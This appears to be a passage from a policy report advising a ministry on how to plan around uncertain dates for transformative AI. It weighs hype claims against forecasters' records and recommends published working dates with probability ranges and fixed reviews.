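*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a more hostile account. It defines "deep hype" as promising a transformation of civilisation at a time too indefinite for anyone to check. The paper argues that AI leaders describe AGI as close, which justifies fast investment and light regulation, but also as distant and uncertain, so nobody can hold them to a date. It connects this with rivalry between the United States and China and with OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest for a private technology start-up.

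Uncertainty can also justify delay. Belsunces Gonçalves recalls that companies once manufactured doubt about tobacco and climate change to delay regulation. An AI company could similarly tell a government that the technology is too uncertain to regulate, while telling investors that it is about to arrive.

The paper is theoretical and draws on public statements, so it doesn't show that naming an earlier date brings in more money. Some of its examples also don't fit its argument well. It lists Shane Legg's 2011 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 among many shifting dates, but Legg was still using 2028 in 2026, when he reportedly raised the chance to 65%. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI resembling a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. He has a financial interest in people believing this forecast, but they will be able to check whether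 it was right.

In forecasters' defense, Ord explains in the Forethought essay that both AI's promoters and people worried about existential risk talk about early dates because an early arrival is possible and would matter enormously, whether or not they think it likely. In 2025 some forecasters, including Kokotajlo, moved their dates later, which Sarma and colleagues regard as healthy. A group that only wanted to excite investors would have had little reason to publish such a change, or to recommend delaying superintelligence until 2040.

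That defends independent forecasters well and company heads less well, since company heads raise money on the expectation of AGI. A forecaster with an interest in a date may still be right about it. In Todd's comparison, the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The ministry should ask who gains from a forecast, then check the forecaster's record before discounting it.

### Uncertainty as an excuse

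A minister who accepts that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive can still plan badly. Ord considers two such mistakes common in policy: choosing whichever credible date one prefers, and waiting for the uncertainty to go away.

Suppose the finance department assumes that AI will arrive in 2050, because then it needn't pay for pension reform in this strategy. The digital department assumes 2028, because that helps its budget request. Both dates fall within the 80% interval of the two-rate example, and each department could find experts to support its date. But the finance department hasn't prepared for the 66% chance that AI arrives within twenty years, and the digital department has no plan if AI hasn't arrived by 2028.

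Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on futures that are comfortable and seem probable. Planners can guard against this by agreeing on the probabilities before anyone works out how each date would affect the budget. The ministry can also ask each department whether it would defend the same date if doing so cost the department money.

Waiting to choose a date leaves the present policy in place. For the labour ministry, that means training accountants and funding pensions from wages, which suits a late arrival. A minister who says it is too early to decide is therefore planning for a late arrival without saying so. Ord compares the problem to a race that could be a sprint or a marathon. A runner who waits to find out which it is loses time either way.

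### Using a working date

The ministry still needs dates in its plans so that people working on different parts of a project finish together. Suppose the profits tax needs both a law and a computer system to collect it. The lawyers expect AI soon and plan to finish in year 5, while the computer team expects it later and plans to finish in year 12. The tax can't raise money until both are ready in year 12, so the chance of having it in time is 44%. If both teams aimed for year 8, the chance would be 53%, and the lawyers would have three more years to draft the law.

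Moore's Law helped chipmakers coordinate. Their industry association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so companies, investors and governments could plan around the same rate of progress. The American encryption deadlines also coordinate work, without predicting when a quantum computer will arrive.

The ministry can use a working date honestly if it publishes a range with it, says when it will review the date, and prepares for AI to arrive much earlier or later. In the two-rate example, the ministry could adopt 2035 as its working date and state that there is a 10% chance AI arrives by 2027 and a 10% chance it still hasn't arrived in 2106.

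The range should be stated in plain words. Ord notes that almost everyone would take Kokotajlo's median of about four years to mean between three and five. He thinks a policymaker would understand the distribution better as "no idea when it will happen", followed by the range, though he admits this leaves out some information. The ministry's economists need the full distribution for their calculations, but a minister giving an interview can use Ord's version.

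Fixed reviews, such as every April and October, keep officials from moving the date after each alarming headline. They also give the ministry a chance to explain a change that may look odd. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2031 and the ministry has learned nothing else, the median in the two-rate example moves from 2035 to 2049. Unless the ministry has warned parliament that this could happen, a fourteen-year revision after a five-year wait will look like an admission that the strategy was wrong.

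The plan should specify which work the ministry would stop in 2028, and how it would pay emergency support, if transformative AI arrives early. It should also specify which projects would continue if transformative AI has not arrived by 2045, and who would still be paying for them.

The ministry should base its schedule on the working date, but use the whole distribution of possible arrival dates to decide which projects are worth starting. The ten-year project with a payoff of 5 would finish in 2036, a year after the working date, but the ministry should still start it because it is worth more than twice as much as the one-year project.
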